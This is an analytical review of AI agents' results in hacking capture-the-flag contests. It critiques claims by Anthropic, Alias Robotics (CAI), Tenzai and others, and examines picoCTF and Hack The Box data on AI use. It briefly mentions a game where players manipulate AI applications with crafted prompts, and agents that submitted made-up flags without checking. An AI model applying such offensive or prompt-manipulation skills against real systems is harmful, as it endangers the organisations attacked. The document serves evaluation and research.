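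Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted. One of three invited research groups and one of two invited AI developers did. CAI's makers and several individuals volunteered. Petrov and Volkov suspect that the start-ups already had customers and didn't need to prove themselves in public. Some of the strongest agents may therefore have been missing, and those that were entered probably belonged to people who expected to do well.

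Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. It sells security training, and its briefing recommends that companies invest in training people to work with AI.

### Autonomous agents against students with AI help

Tang and colleagues' campus contest gives a closer comparison, because the researchers controlled the agents and logged much of the human teams' activity. It lasted 24 hours and had 95 participants, 41 of whom joined the study. The researchers gave those 41 a chat assistant called CTFriend, which used the same three Claude models as the agents, so the human teams also had access to AI.

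The best agent, a company's proprietary system running Claude Sonnet 4.5, earned 4,900 of the 7,700 points. That would have placed it second among the 43 human teams (a count inferred from their solve rates). It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model use. Claude Code with the same model earned 4,600 points and would have tied for third.

The evaluation favored these two agents in some ways. Tang and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt for Claude Code and reported the best one, so its score benefits from a prompt chosen using the contest's own challenges. The proprietary agent's developers ran it themselves on a 64-core server, while the other agents ran on 8-core machines. Tang and colleagues had also picked the proprietary agent because it was among the top performers in NeuroGrid.

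The average agent was much closer to the average human team. The table gives the mean solve rate per challenge for the human teams and for all 12 combinations of harness and model:

| Category | Challenges | Human teams | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics | 4 | 33% | 44% |
| Cryptography | 3 | 47% | 50% |
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 20% | 17% |
| Web | 2 | 7% | 21% |
| Other | 5 | 17% | 28% |
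| All | 17 | 25% | 33% |

Tang and colleagues report much larger differences, such as 55.62 percentage points for the "other" category, but that figure is the sum of the differences on five challenges. The average difference is 11 points. The agents' average also includes several weak combinations, so it understates what a good agent could do.

When teams with access to Claude lost to Claude working alone, Tang and colleagues blamed the human players, and the chat logs support this to some extent. Before the contest, most participants expected to work with the model by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this". Players typically ran a suggested command and returned the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after review. Participants with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of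 their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little experience.

But the agents also had better tools. A participant had to copy commands and results between the chat and a terminal, while an agent could run hundreds of commands without a break. A fairer test of human involvement would give some teams the same autonomous agent and let them step in when they wanted.

The proprietary agent's developers tried something close to this on the five challenges it had failed. With a person watching and giving occasional hints, it solved two more, which would have been enough for first place. In one case, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a display. The person told it to analyse the code instead and supplied a word list that a firewall had blocked. This shows how little help an agent may need, but the developers already knew where it had failed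 and did not compare the result with another unaided attempt.

RAND, a US research institute, found a similar contrast on a different set of challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe an earlier study in which AI gave participants no statistically significant benefit and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. When the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. These models were newer than those the participants had used, so less human involvement can't explain all of the improvement.

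### Logs from a contest for AI-assisted teams

Xi and colleagues studied how much autonomy teams gave AI models in the 2025 CSAW contest, which required every team to use one. The main track had 16 challenges over ten days. Of the 75 teams that registered, 38 took part and 22 submitted valid work.

| Type of team | Teams | Mean solves | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working with a model | 17 | 2.7 | 1–8 |
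| Autonomous agent | 2 | 5.5 | 5–6 |
| Mixture of both | 3 | 7.7 | 5–9 |

The order suggests that more automation helps and that some human guidance helps further. But the smaller groups had only two and three teams, so a single different entry could change the order. The best team in the first group solved more challenges than either team with an autonomous agent. Xi and colleagues also warn that teams able to build an agent probably already had more security and engineering experience, so the difference may be due more to that experience than to the method.

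Solved challenges made up only 30% of the score, while creativity counted for 50%, and a team could earn a bonus for an autonomous system even if it solved nothing. Teams that wanted to win therefore had reason to spend time on unusual designs.

Xi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify 48 logged conversations from the 17 teams in the first group. They checked 15 by hand and agreed with 12 of the labels. In 29 conversations the model led the work while the person mainly asked for answers, and these lasted fewer than two rounds on average. Only seven showed a real division of labour, and these averaged about ten rounds. As in the campus contest, many people who could have guided the model gave it the problem to solve instead.

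The organisers had included the correct flags in the challenge files so that teams could check their work. A correct flag therefore didn't prove that a team had solved the challenge, and the logs were essential. In one submission, a script followed the right steps to break a pair of RSA encryption keys but then printed a flag that someone had typed into it, so it was unclear from the log whether the calculation had produced the flag. In another, a person told a supposedly autonomous agent which flaws to exploit. Xi and colleagues excluded six submissions for problems of this kind in 2025.

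### Contests in 2026

By 2026, some of the largest contests no longer separated humans from AI. Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark let teams register AI agent accounts alongside their human members. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports 93 such accounts across 54 teams. These accounts made up 2.7% of registered accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had an agent, as did 33 of the top 100, or about 60% of all teams with an agent.

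This doesn't mean that adding an agent would lift an average team into the top 100, because strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents. According to ITPro's *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (2026), Hack The Box itself says the findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better". The number of teams that solved every challenge rose from 3 in 2025 to 15 in 2026, but the challenges and the teams also changed.

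An autonomous agent developed by KAIST and the Codegate Security Forum joined the July final of Codegate, a Korean contest, as a special guest (The Korea Times, *Mind against machine*, 2026). It had to find vulnerabilities and work out patches at the same time as the human finalists, and it came 18th in the general division (유, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, 2026). The finalists had come through a field of more than 3,300 participants, so this result can't be compared with CAI's 20th place in an event that anyone could enter.

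LakeCTF also banned AI from its final that year, which EPFL hosted in person for ten teams. In-person finals like this could provide a cleaner human baseline for an agent that attempts the same challenges separately, but that baseline would represent only elite players.

AI teams have also competed as defenders. In a 2026 contest, professional attackers tried to break into networks run by college students. Anthropic arranged for a team of up to 32 AI agents to compete against ten teams of eight students. The agents worked with little human help and finished seventh of the 11 teams, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Defending a network is a different task from breaking into one, so the result is at most indirect evidence about offensive ability.

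## Results that developers report from their own entries

Most AI systems in live contests compete outside any controlled comparison. The company that built the system enters it, decides when to stop it and publishes the result. Anthropic, the Spanish firm Alias Robotics and the Israeli start-up Tenzai have all done this, and their reports differ a good deal in how much they include about failures.

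### Anthropic's seven contests of 2025

Between February and June 2025, Anthropic entered Claude in five CTFs and two rounds of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which student teams keep a vulnerable network running while the organisers attack it.

| Contest | Challenges solved | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC qualifier, February | (defence) | 10th of 28 |
| picoCTF, March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
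| AI vs. Humans, March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| CCDC regional, March | (defence) | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | 0 | – |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | 0 | – |
| Airbnb's contest, June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Anthropic says Claude often placed in the top 25%. By these ranks, it did so in three of the seven contests: picoCTF, AI vs. Humans and Airbnb's. In picoCTF, it placed in the top 3% of registered teams and the top 5% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

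Claude scored zero in both PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier, which are among the hardest CTFs. After PlaidCTF, Anthropic expected Claude to do badly in the qualifier, but entered anyway and published both results. A contest can be too hard to measure an agent's ability, just as a saturated one is too easy. About 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF also solved nothing, so Claude's zero there puts it level with most of the field and doesn't show how close it came to solving a challenge.

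Claude's two defensive ranks need adjusting for advantages and a handicap that the human teams didn't have. In the qualifier, the attackers targeted Claude less aggressively than the human teams, but Anthropic had mistakenly given it an outdated tool for running commands. In the regional round, the students had to defend physical devices such as security cameras, and Claude didn't.

### What the time curves show

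Airbnb invited teams of up to five people from large technology companies to its contest. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour and was then in 4th place. It solved only two more in the next two days and finished 39th. The final score of 15 does not show how early most of the solves came.

There are at least two possible reasons for the plateau. The remaining challenges may have been beyond the model, or the agent may have lost track of its work during a long run, and Anthropic did have trouble with long runs. When the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) was nearly full, Claude wrote a summary of its progress to a file and continued from that. This mostly worked, but in the CCDC qualifier Claude eventually produced quasi-philosophical musings instead of defending the network. A developer could separate the two explanations by starting fresh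 copies of the agent on the unsolved challenges, since fresh copies would do no better if the challenges were beyond the model.

In the CCDC regional, Claude lost track of its task because of an animation on one server. The server played an animated aquarium, drawn in text characters, whenever anyone logged in. The fish filled Claude's context window, and the automatic summary described the fish but not the task, so the next copy of Claude started without knowing that it was supposed to be logging on to the server. A person would have ignored the animation. The failure did not involve security knowledge and could probably be fixed with a small change to the harness, so it is weak evidence about the model.

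The picoCTF curve shows that a single rank can combine results from several systems. Claude progressed most slowly while a researcher typed challenge details into the ordinary chat website. It was much faster with direct access to Kali Linux, an operating system with security tools installed. Its 297th-place finish includes results from both methods, and it would probably have done better using Kali from the start.

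In AI vs. Humans, the researcher running Claude was moving house and started it 32 minutes late. Speed broke ties, so Claude lost several places. Anthropic shifted Claude's progress curve to the official start time and estimates that Claude would have come 22nd overall and first among the eight AI teams. This estimate conflicts with the standings that Petrov and Volkov published, in which CAI came 20th and Palisade's Claude Code agent came 21st, so a team in 22nd would have been third among the AI teams. Anthropic may have used a different version of the scoreboard.

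The shifted curve also shows Claude keeping pace with the fastest human team for about 17 minutes. Several copies of Claude were working on different challenges at the time, so this is a comparison between two teams.

### CAI's five contests

Alias Robotics entered its agent framework, CAI, in five contests in 2025. *Cybersecurity AI*, the company's paper on the results, concludes that Jeopardy contests have become a "solved game" for well-engineered agents.

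| Contest | Field | Best rank during the contest | Final rank | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 163 teams | 6th | 21st | 19 of 20 flags |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 teams | 22nd | 859th | 30 of 77 flags |
| Dragos OT CTF | Over 1,200 teams | 1st | 6th | 32 of 34 challenges |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 teams | 14th | 21st | 11,500 of 16,000 points |
| NeuroGrid | 155 AI teams | 1st | 1st | 41 of 45 flags |

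CAI's paper claims first place at multiple events, but CAI finished first only at NeuroGrid, where it was ranked against other AI teams. Help Net Security reports that the best human-only team there solved four more challenges than the best AI team. CAI's paper counts 45 flags for the 36 challenges, so some challenges presumably had more than one flag. In the four contests that ranked CAI against people, it never finished higher than sixth.

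Alias Robotics attributes the lower final ranks to planned pauses. This is plausible for Cyber Apocalypse, where the company stopped CAI three hours into the 72-hour event, but nobody knows how many more flags CAI would have found.

The pause explains much less in AI vs. Humans, where CAI already had 19 of the 20 flags when it stopped. It could have moved up the ranking only by solving the last challenge, which Anthropic says every AI team failed.

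It also explains little at Dragos, a 48-hour contest on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. CAI led at around the seventh hour. Its score reached 18,900 points after 20.3 hours and then stopped rising, and Alias Robotics paused CAI almost four hours later. CAI had two challenges left, one that no team solved and one worth 1,000 points. The three top-scoring teams each finished with 19,900 points, 1,000 more than CAI.

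CAI also slowed sharply at Pointer Overflow, a 64-day contest that it joined on day 51. It solved 44 challenges in its first 8.5 hours, or about five an hour, but only 14 in the other 15.5 hours that it ran, or about one an hour. The paper nevertheless estimates that CAI would have reached the maximum of 16,000 points in about 80 hours, compared with 31 to 54 days for the leading teams. This estimate assumes that the remaining challenges were no harder than those CAI had already solved. The comparison also sets CAI's hours against calendar days, during which people were presumably also sleeping, studying and working.

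CAI's record doesn't support the claim that Jeopardy contests are "solved" if that means an agent can find nearly every flag in any of them. Its share of flags ranged from 39% in Cyber Apocalypse, where it ran for only three hours, to 95% in AI vs. Humans. The NeuroGrid result is direct evidence against the claim if "solved" means beating the best people. The paper's limitations section also qualifies the claim. According to that section, about 5% of challenges still resist automation, and success in CTFs doesn't guarantee success against real organisations.

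*The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a player who has won Australia's largest CTF several times, argues that frontier AI has broken the open format because the scoreboard no longer measures human skill cleanly. This is easier to defend than the claim that agents can win contests, because it could be true even if no agent ever wins one. It only requires enough teams to use AI without others being able to tell how much.

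### "37% faster" and "20 times faster"

CAI's paper says that at Dragos it was 37% faster to 10,000 points than elite human teams. The times it lists for CAI and the top five human teams give a different impression:

| Team | Hours to reach 10,000 points | Final points |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 5.42 | 18,900 |
| Adamastor | 5.59 | 18,900 |
| TugaPwners | 5.84 | 18,900 |
| OTóż.to | 7.13 | 19,900 |
| Gr1dGuardi4ns | 7.47 | 19,900 |
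| hxteam | 20.37 | 19,900 |

CAI took 3% less time than the fastest human team, a lead of about ten minutes. The 37% advantage is in points per hour, where CAI earned 1,846 and the five human teams averaged 1,347. Leaving out hxteam, a slow starter, reduces that advantage to 18%. The paper gives the five teams' average time as 6.43 hours, but the times in the table average 9.28 hours.

The three teams that took longest to reach 10,000 points all finished ahead of CAI. With six teams this could be due to chance, but it is a good reason not to treat early speed as a measure of ability on hard challenges.

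The "20 times" figure comes from the NeuroGrid contest, where CAI reached 10,517 points in 64 minutes. The paper's discussion section says human teams needed more than 24 hours to reach that score, but its account of the contest attributes the 24 hours to 0ca, a rival AI entry that relied on a free model until the last day. The figure therefore doesn't show how CAI compares with human teams.

The paper also says CAI kept up a steady pace at NeuroGrid while its rivals slowed down. It supports this by comparing CAI's average over the whole run with the rivals' rates in their last 24 hours. CAI's own scores show that it slowed down too:

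First 6 hours: 20,842 / 6 ≈ 3,470 points per hour

Next 37 hours: (33,917 − 20,842) / 37 ≈ 350 points per hour

The two rivals ended at 163 and 245 points per hour. Late in the contest, CAI was still faster than either, but its rate had also fallen by about 90%.

### Model, harness and human help

CAI normally runs on alias1, a model that Alias Robotics developed, and hands difficult steps to a stronger one such as Claude Opus 4.5. It decides when to do so partly from perplexity, a measure of how unsure a model was about the text it wrote:

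perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to each of the N tokens it produced. A model that was certain of every token has a perplexity of 1, and one that gave every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. CAI combines perplexity with the model's own estimate of its confidence. When the result crosses a threshold, another model takes over for a set number of steps, k. In one place in the paper, the switch happens when the combined measure rises above the threshold, but in another it happens when the measure falls below it. Outsiders trying to rebuild the system from the paper would have to guess which is correct.

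Alias Robotics says this arrangement cuts the cost of a billion tokens from $5,940 to $119. In its cost table, setting k to 20, 10 or 2 brings the cost to k% of the full price. The same figures would result from assuming that Claude handles k% of the tokens and alias1 is free. Alias Robotics does treat alias1 as practically free, because it sells subscriptions with unlimited use. The $119 is therefore a projection, not the recorded cost of any of the five contests.

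The contest results also can't show how much alias1, Claude and the software around them each contributed. Measuring this would require running the same challenges with one part changed at a time, as Tang and colleagues did in their campus contest.

The amount of human help is unclear too. The paper calls CAI autonomous but also says people operate it remotely through its human-in-the-loop features.

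Some of the early points were easy, as one of the paper's examples shows. For a 400-point challenge at Dragos, CAI listed the readable text in a program, searched it for the word "flag" and found the answer in under seven minutes. The challenge's hint pointed to this method, so the solve was legitimate.

### Tenzai's six platforms

In March 2026, Tenzai announced that its agent had ranked in the top 1% on six CTF platforms: websec.fr, dreamhack.io, websec.co.il, hack.arrrg.de, pwnable.tw and Lakera's game Agent Breaker. The company says the agent performs better than about 99% of participants, or more than 125,000 human experts. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) and OODA Loop's *This Startup's AI Beat 99% Of Humans In Six Elite Hacking Competitions* both attribute the result to the company, so they don't count as separate evidence.

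Tenzai says it chose competitions with tens of thousands of participants and challenges of increasing difficulty. It added specialised ones such as Agent Breaker, in which players manipulate AI applications with carefully worded prompts. Many of the six competitions restrict access to write-ups, so Tenzai argues that the answers are very unlikely to be in its models' training data.

These criteria are sensible but leave some gaps. Not all write-ups are restricted. For example, Donato's *Conquering Lakera AI's Agent Breaker* publicly walks through that game's first levels. Restricting write-ups also doesn't prevent a company from tuning its agent on a platform's challenges, which Tenzai describes as fixed in number.

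Tenzai's choice of platforms also suits its product, which is automated security testing of companies' applications. The flaws it lists, such as ways around a login and cases where changing an identifier opens another user's records, are typical of web applications. The announcement doesn't say whether Tenzai tried any other platforms. The six successes would be much stronger evidence if the company had named the six platforms in advance.

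### What "99% of 125,000" can hide

The announcement gives no rank or number of users for any single platform. If Tenzai added the users together, one large platform could dominate the total. Take these invented figures:

| | Accounts | Agent's rank | Accounts behind the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large platform | 100,000 | 100th | 99,900 |
| Each of five small platforms | 5,000 | 200th | 4,800 |
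| All six together | 125,000 | – | 123,900 (99.1%) |

The agent could be ahead of 99% of all accounts and still miss the top 1% on five of the six platforms. Tenzai may mean that the agent reached the top 1% on each platform, but outsiders can't confirm this without its rank on each one.

Calling all 125,000 people experts is also hard to justify, because many of them may have barely used the sites. If only a tenth of the accounts belonged to people who made a serious attempt, the top 1% of all accounts would be the top 10% of those people.

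Absolute ranks avoid this problem, because inactive accounts at the bottom don't change who is 100th. *This startups AI beat 99% of humans* (Griffin, 2026) reports that the agent reached the top 100 in most of the six but never came first. These ranks are more informative than the percentile and suggest that the agent solved many challenges that most users had not.

These sites also have no deadline for people or agents, so the agent doesn't have an unfair advantage in time. But rank depends on persistence as well as skill. Someone who solves ten very hard challenges and loses interest may rank below someone who works through most of the list. An agent doesn't lose interest, so it can rise far in the ranking by solving every challenge it is able to. At Airbnb's contest, by contrast, Claude's rank fell because human teams kept solving challenges after it had stopped making progress.

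According to Griffin, running the models on all six platforms cost $5,000. Tenzai has put its average cost at $12.92, presumably per challenge, which would mean about 390 challenges. It isn't clear whether the average includes failed attempts. The $5,000 doesn't include the work of building the agent, but paying a skilled penetration tester to solve hundreds of challenges would almost certainly cost much more.

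Tenzai adapts models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so its result, like CAI's, doesn't show how much of the performance came from the models and how much from what the developer added. Someone using the same models with ordinary tools might do nearly as well or far worse. Tenzai's announcement includes no transcripts, so readers also can't tell from it whether the agent solved each challenge or found an exposed flag.

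Tenzai also calls its agent the first autonomous system to reach the top 1% of such competitions. The year before, CAI placed sixth among more than 1,200 teams at Dragos, which is within the top 0.5%. Whether that result contradicts Tenzai's claim depends on how much people steered CAI and how elite one considers the competitors.

Pavel Gurvich, Tenzai's chief executive, says a small group of exceptional hackers still outperforms current AI systems.

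### What an outsider can check

A developer's report on its own entry is reasonable evidence that the system achieved the result at least once when run by the people who built it, but weak evidence of how often it would do so again or how it would perform for someone else.

Veria Labs reported that its agent solved all 52 challenges and won BSidesSF CTF 2026. Its system runs several models on the same challenge, each in its own container, and a coordinator passes useful findings between them. Shapira checked the public scoreboard on CTFtime and found that Veria Labs had finished first of 688 teams, but 16 teams had the same maximum score, so a tiebreak decided first place. Veria Labs's claim is accurate, but the tie gives a better idea of how the agent compared with good human teams.

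Some reported figures also differ slightly. CAI's paper ranks it 21st in AI vs. Humans, one place lower than the organisers' standings do, and Anthropic counts two fewer teams in that event than the paper does. These differences are too small to matter here. A difference like the one between CAI's first place during the Dragos contest and its sixth place at the end matters much more, and checking the final standings is enough to resolve it.

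The scoreboard doesn't record how much people helped, so it can't be used to check a team's claim that its entry was autonomous. AUTOCRYPT (2026), a vehicle-security company, announced in August that its team had beaten 82 others in the Car Hacking Village CTF, a side contest at DEF CON. The team solved every challenge within the first 25 hours of the 50-hour contest. The company describes a joint effort in which several AI agents searched for flaws and human researchers reviewed the findings and chose the next step.

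Developers could, with little effort, make their claims much easier to check by announcing the contest, team name and agent version before the start, then publishing the full logs and total spending afterwards. Outsiders could then count the failures, see when people stepped in and check how the agent won each flag. For a standing platform, the developer would also need to name its account and list the challenges it had used during development.

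### The hardest contests up to October 2026

Anthropic's two scores of zero date from April 2025 and are a poor guide to how well current models perform. Later results from contests at this level are hard to interpret, partly because human teams now use AI too.

In May 2026, 686 teams competed in the DEF CON qualifier and 12 advanced. 이 reports in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* that the organisers restricted solving by AI alone and penalised it in the scoring. They allowed AI without limits in the August final, which used the attack-defence format. CAI's paper recommends that format because live opponents are expected to be harder to automate against than fixed puzzles. 이 reports the placings of the Korean teams, two of which came second and third, but gives no separate score for an AI entrant. Human teams earned those placings with an unknown amount of AI help, so the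 placings can't show whether the format resists automation.

Codegate's final in July offers a more direct result, because KAIST's agent had its own place in the ranking. *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최* (정, 2026) describes a 24-hour contest in which the agent worked on the same problems as the human finalists. The agent finished 18th. During the first day it had stood 7th, though the order was changing often, according to 김 (2026), in *[현장] "KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경"*.

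*88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지* (박, 2026) reports that 20 teams from eight countries had qualified for that division. The agent finished close to last, whether it was one of the 20 or an extra entrant, but it could still be better than most of the teams that failed to qualify.

유 takes the result as a sign that AI still can't match human strategy and judgement on complex problems. The same article says strategies for combining several AI models helped decide who won. If the leading teams also used AI, the agent's 18th place doesn't show how it would have done against people working without AI.

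## What platform records show about the human comparison

KAIST's agent finished 18th at Codegate, but the teams it played against may have used AI too, and the same doubt now applies to most contest results. A rank depends on who else is playing, so an agent that hasn't changed will lose places if other players start using AI. Carnegie Mellon University and Hack The Box have published several years of records from contests they organise, which give some idea of how fast the human competition is changing.

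### How an unchanged agent loses places

Suppose that an agent solves 15 of 20 challenges in a contest with 1,000 human teams. If no team uses AI, 5% of them beat the agent. If every team uses it, 40% do. When a share q of the teams uses AI, and those teams are a random sample of the field, the share that beats the agent is

0.05 × (1 − q) + 0.40 × q

| Human teams using AI | Teams ahead of the agent | Agent's position |
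|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 51st (top 5%) |
| 20% | 120 | 121st (top 12%) |
| 50% | 225 | 226th (top 23%) |
| 100% | 400 | 401st (top 40%) |

The agent solves the same 15 challenges in every row. In a contest where challenges lose value with each solve, its points would fall as well.

Real teams don't adopt AI at random. If the 50 teams that already beat the agent adopt AI first, the agent stays in 51st place and only the top places become harder to reach. An agent can also gain places without improving if strong teams that dislike AI stop entering.

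Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes the human version of this effect. A security tester who came fifth at BSidesSF in 2025, playing alone, estimates that the same approach without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. This is one person's guess about a new set of challenges, but the tester's skill had presumably not fallen much in a year.

### Six years of picoCTF

The longer record comes from picoCTF. Kearns and colleagues compared its annual contests from 2021 to 2026 and looked most closely at the serious competitors just below the best, the teams ranked 6th to 50th.

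| Year | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Score gap between 1st and 50th | Top teams that finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71% | 5,150 points | 0% |
| 2022 | 92% | 1,000 points | 0% |
| 2023 | 79% | 1,800 points | 4% |
| 2024 | 88% | 1,500 points | 6% |
| 2025 | 81% | 1,500 points | 0% |
| 2026 | 100% | 0 points | 18% |

The contest lasted 14 days until 2024 and 10 days in the last two years, so the 2026 teams solved more in less time. The 2022 score gap isn't directly comparable with the gaps in other years because the challenge set was larger that year.

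This table doesn't show the early signs of compression that Kearns and colleagues see in 2025. The score gap was the same as in 2024, and the teams ranked 6th to 50th solved a smaller share of the hard challenges. The clear break comes in 2026. A gap of zero means that the contest had no challenge hard enough to separate the top fifty teams, not that they are equally good. The same thing happens when agents saturate a fixed benchmark.

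The first solves also came much sooner in 2026. For each hard challenge, Kearns and colleagues measured the time from the start of the contest until any team solved it. The median ranged from 40 to 340 minutes in the five earlier contests and was 5 minutes in 2026. The mean fell from 309 minutes in 2021 to 29 in 2026. These figures describe only the fastest team on each challenge, so a few well-automated teams could have produced the whole drop.

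A handful of teams could not have produced the changes further down the ranking. Across the field, the solve rate on hard challenges rose from 5–7% to more than 18%. Half of the US middle and high school teams solved at least one hard challenge, up from about one in five the year before. Nearly half of the active first-time participants also solved at least one, compared with 20–26% in most earlier years.

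This makes results such as Claude's 297th place in 2025 out of date. Claude would presumably have ranked lower in 2026 for solving the same share of challenges, but estimating how much lower would require the full distribution of scores.

### Why AI is the likeliest cause

picoCTF's logs show when each account submitted a flag and whether it was correct, but not what the player used to find it. Kearns and colleagues therefore make their case for AI by arguing against three other explanations: leaked flags, easier challenges and a more talented field.

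Leaked solutions are the easiest explanation for the 2026 speed-up to dismiss. In earlier years, a leak led to a cluster of late solves among lower-ranked teams. The 2026 speed-up began as soon as the contest opened, on new challenges, and included the top-ranked teams.

Kearns and colleagues say that the 2026 challenges were as complex as earlier ones and used types of flaw that had historically taken days to solve for the first time. That is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which the median first solve never took more than 340 minutes, though some individual challenges may well have taken days. The organisers know their own material, but the claim of equal difficulty would be better supported if experts working without AI had attempted hard challenges from both 2025 and 2026 and needed about as long for each set.

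Their argument about talent is the weakest. They say a more talented field would have done better across the board, whereas returning players improved less than in the past. But they measure improvement by percentile, so many strong newcomers would push returning players down the ranking whether or not anyone used AI.

The make-up of the field may have changed too. Kearns and colleagues count 2,978 teams in 2026, while Anthropic reported 10,460 registered teams for 2025, though the two sources may count teams differently. If many casual teams did stay away, their absence alone would have raised the average solve rate, but it would not explain the fifty perfect scores.

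AI is still the most likely main cause, mostly because of the timing. Beginners, school teams and top competitors all improved suddenly in the same year, soon after coding agents had become much better. Results also jumped at BSidesSF. According to Include Security, only one team came close to solving every challenge in 2025, while 16 solved them all in 2026, and the ten leading teams had fully automated the work. The tester doesn't think the challenges had become much easier.

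picoCTF's logs also contain traces of agents, including automated scans and wrong flags submitted faster than a person could manage. Some participants contacted the organisers to contest their disqualification. They explained that their agents had found made-up flags on outside websites and submitted them without anyone checking. Such cases prove that some participants used agents, but not how many did. A player who gets the answer from a chatbot and types it in leaves no trace of this kind.

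Researchers need extra tools to observe AI use directly. In the campus contest described earlier, Tang and colleagues could read 2,299 chat messages because they had supplied the AI assistant. They found that participants with little CTF knowledge but a lot of AI experience earned competitive scores, while those with moderate CTF knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a human team's rank now depends partly on how well it uses AI.

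### Are players learning less?

Kearns and colleagues also looked at people who entered picoCTF more than once. Of 800 players who returned before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their percentile, compared with 41% of the 3,824 who returned after 2023. On the web page that introduces the paper, they write that their data show people can now get the right answer without building the skill.

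The white paper is more careful and says the data can't confirm this directly. Like the unchanged agent in the example above, a returning player who works without AI can fall in the ranking, even after learning a lot. Kearns and colleagues accept that this explains part of the 43-point gap but say it can't explain all of it. They don't estimate how large the effect should be.

Their baseline is also weak, because all 800 of the earlier players moved from the 2021 contest to the 2022 one, when a larger beginner track raised newcomers' results. The later group is probably also broader and less specialised. It is reasonable to worry that people learn less when they use AI, but percentiles can't show whether they do. It would be much more informative to compare players who had used AI with players who hadn't, on a test where neither group could use it.

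### Hack The Box's company contests

Hack The Box runs a yearly contest for corporate security teams, now called the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* compares the last three editions:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that solved every challenge | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Median time from the start of the event to a solve | 26.1 hours | 16.3 hours | 13.8 hours |

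This matches the picoCTF record less closely than it first appears to, because the median and full completions changed at different times. About four fifths of the fall in the median came between 2024 and 2025, before full completions jumped. If better agents had caused most of both changes, the median would probably have fallen more in the second year.

The median is also a poor measure of speed. It is based on time since the start of the event, not since a team opened the challenge, and it includes only solved challenges. A team that solves three challenges in hours 1, 2 and 3 has a median of 2 hours. If the team improves and also solves two hard challenges in hours 20 and 30, its median rises to 3 hours. Adding more easy challenges would lower the median even if no team got faster. Hack The Box says in one place that the mix of difficulty was comparable across the three years, but in another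 that both the mix and the number of challenges changed. It calls the figures directional and doesn't attribute them to a single cause.

The 2026 figures on agents cover only agent accounts, not all AI use. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had an agent account, but only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, so a team with an account may never have used it. People may also have submitted flags that a chatbot found, and those flags would count as human. The agent accounts' 4.2% of submitted flags is therefore better read as a minimum for AI's share, and the eight top-25 teams without an agent account can't be treated as a group of unaided humans.

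Some coverage of this report also mixes two contests. In its account of the 2026 results, ITPro states that the strongest human team solved all 36 challenges and the strongest AI team 32, but those numbers come from NeuroGrid, a November 2025 contest that ITPro doesn't name. Help Net Security names NeuroGrid in the text but uses its result as the headline for an article about the 2026 event. A reader could easily conclude that people were still ahead of the AI teams in 2026. The company contest can't show this, because it didn't separate teams with AI from teams without it.

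### Are open contests finished?

*The CTF scene is dead*, a May 2026 essay that declares the open format broken, dates the decisive change to late 2025. Early chatbots could already solve many medium challenges, but the hard ones still decided contests. According to the essay, agents using Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code could solve almost every medium challenge and some hard ones. A team could easily write a program that started one copy of Claude for each challenge, leave it running for an hour and then work on the unsolved challenges. The essay argues that GPT-5.5 made open contests pay-to-win.

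The essay also answers several objections. One is that the hardest finals are still difficult for AI. The essay agrees, but points out that teams reach those finals through easier qualifying rounds, so agents can decide who gets in. Another is that chess survived computers. The essay replies that chess players can't use an engine during a competitive game. It also argues that beginners used to see their progress on the scoreboard, and now feel pushed to use AI before they have learned the basics.

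Some evidence for the other side comes from feedback that Axelle Apvrille, an organiser of the Ph0wn contest, collected from its 2026 players. *CTFs and AI* (Apvrille, 2026) reports that 80% had no grudge against AI. Of all respondents, 30% just wanted to win, 20% saw AI as a new way of solving challenges, and 30% wanted to take their time over a few challenges and learn. Fewer than 30% had a paid AI account, which she takes as evidence against the pay-to-win claim.

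But a feedback form reaches only people who still play, and the essay is largely about people who have stopped. The third group in Apvrille's survey also seems close to what the essay's author misses. Include Security's tester gives a more useful account of the role of money. A $100-a-month plan was enough to solve almost every challenge at BSidesSF but not nearly enough to reach the top ten, where teams ran many agents in parallel and started them the moment a challenge appeared. Money seems to matter more for solving challenges first than for solving them at all, and speed decides the ranking when many teams finish everything.

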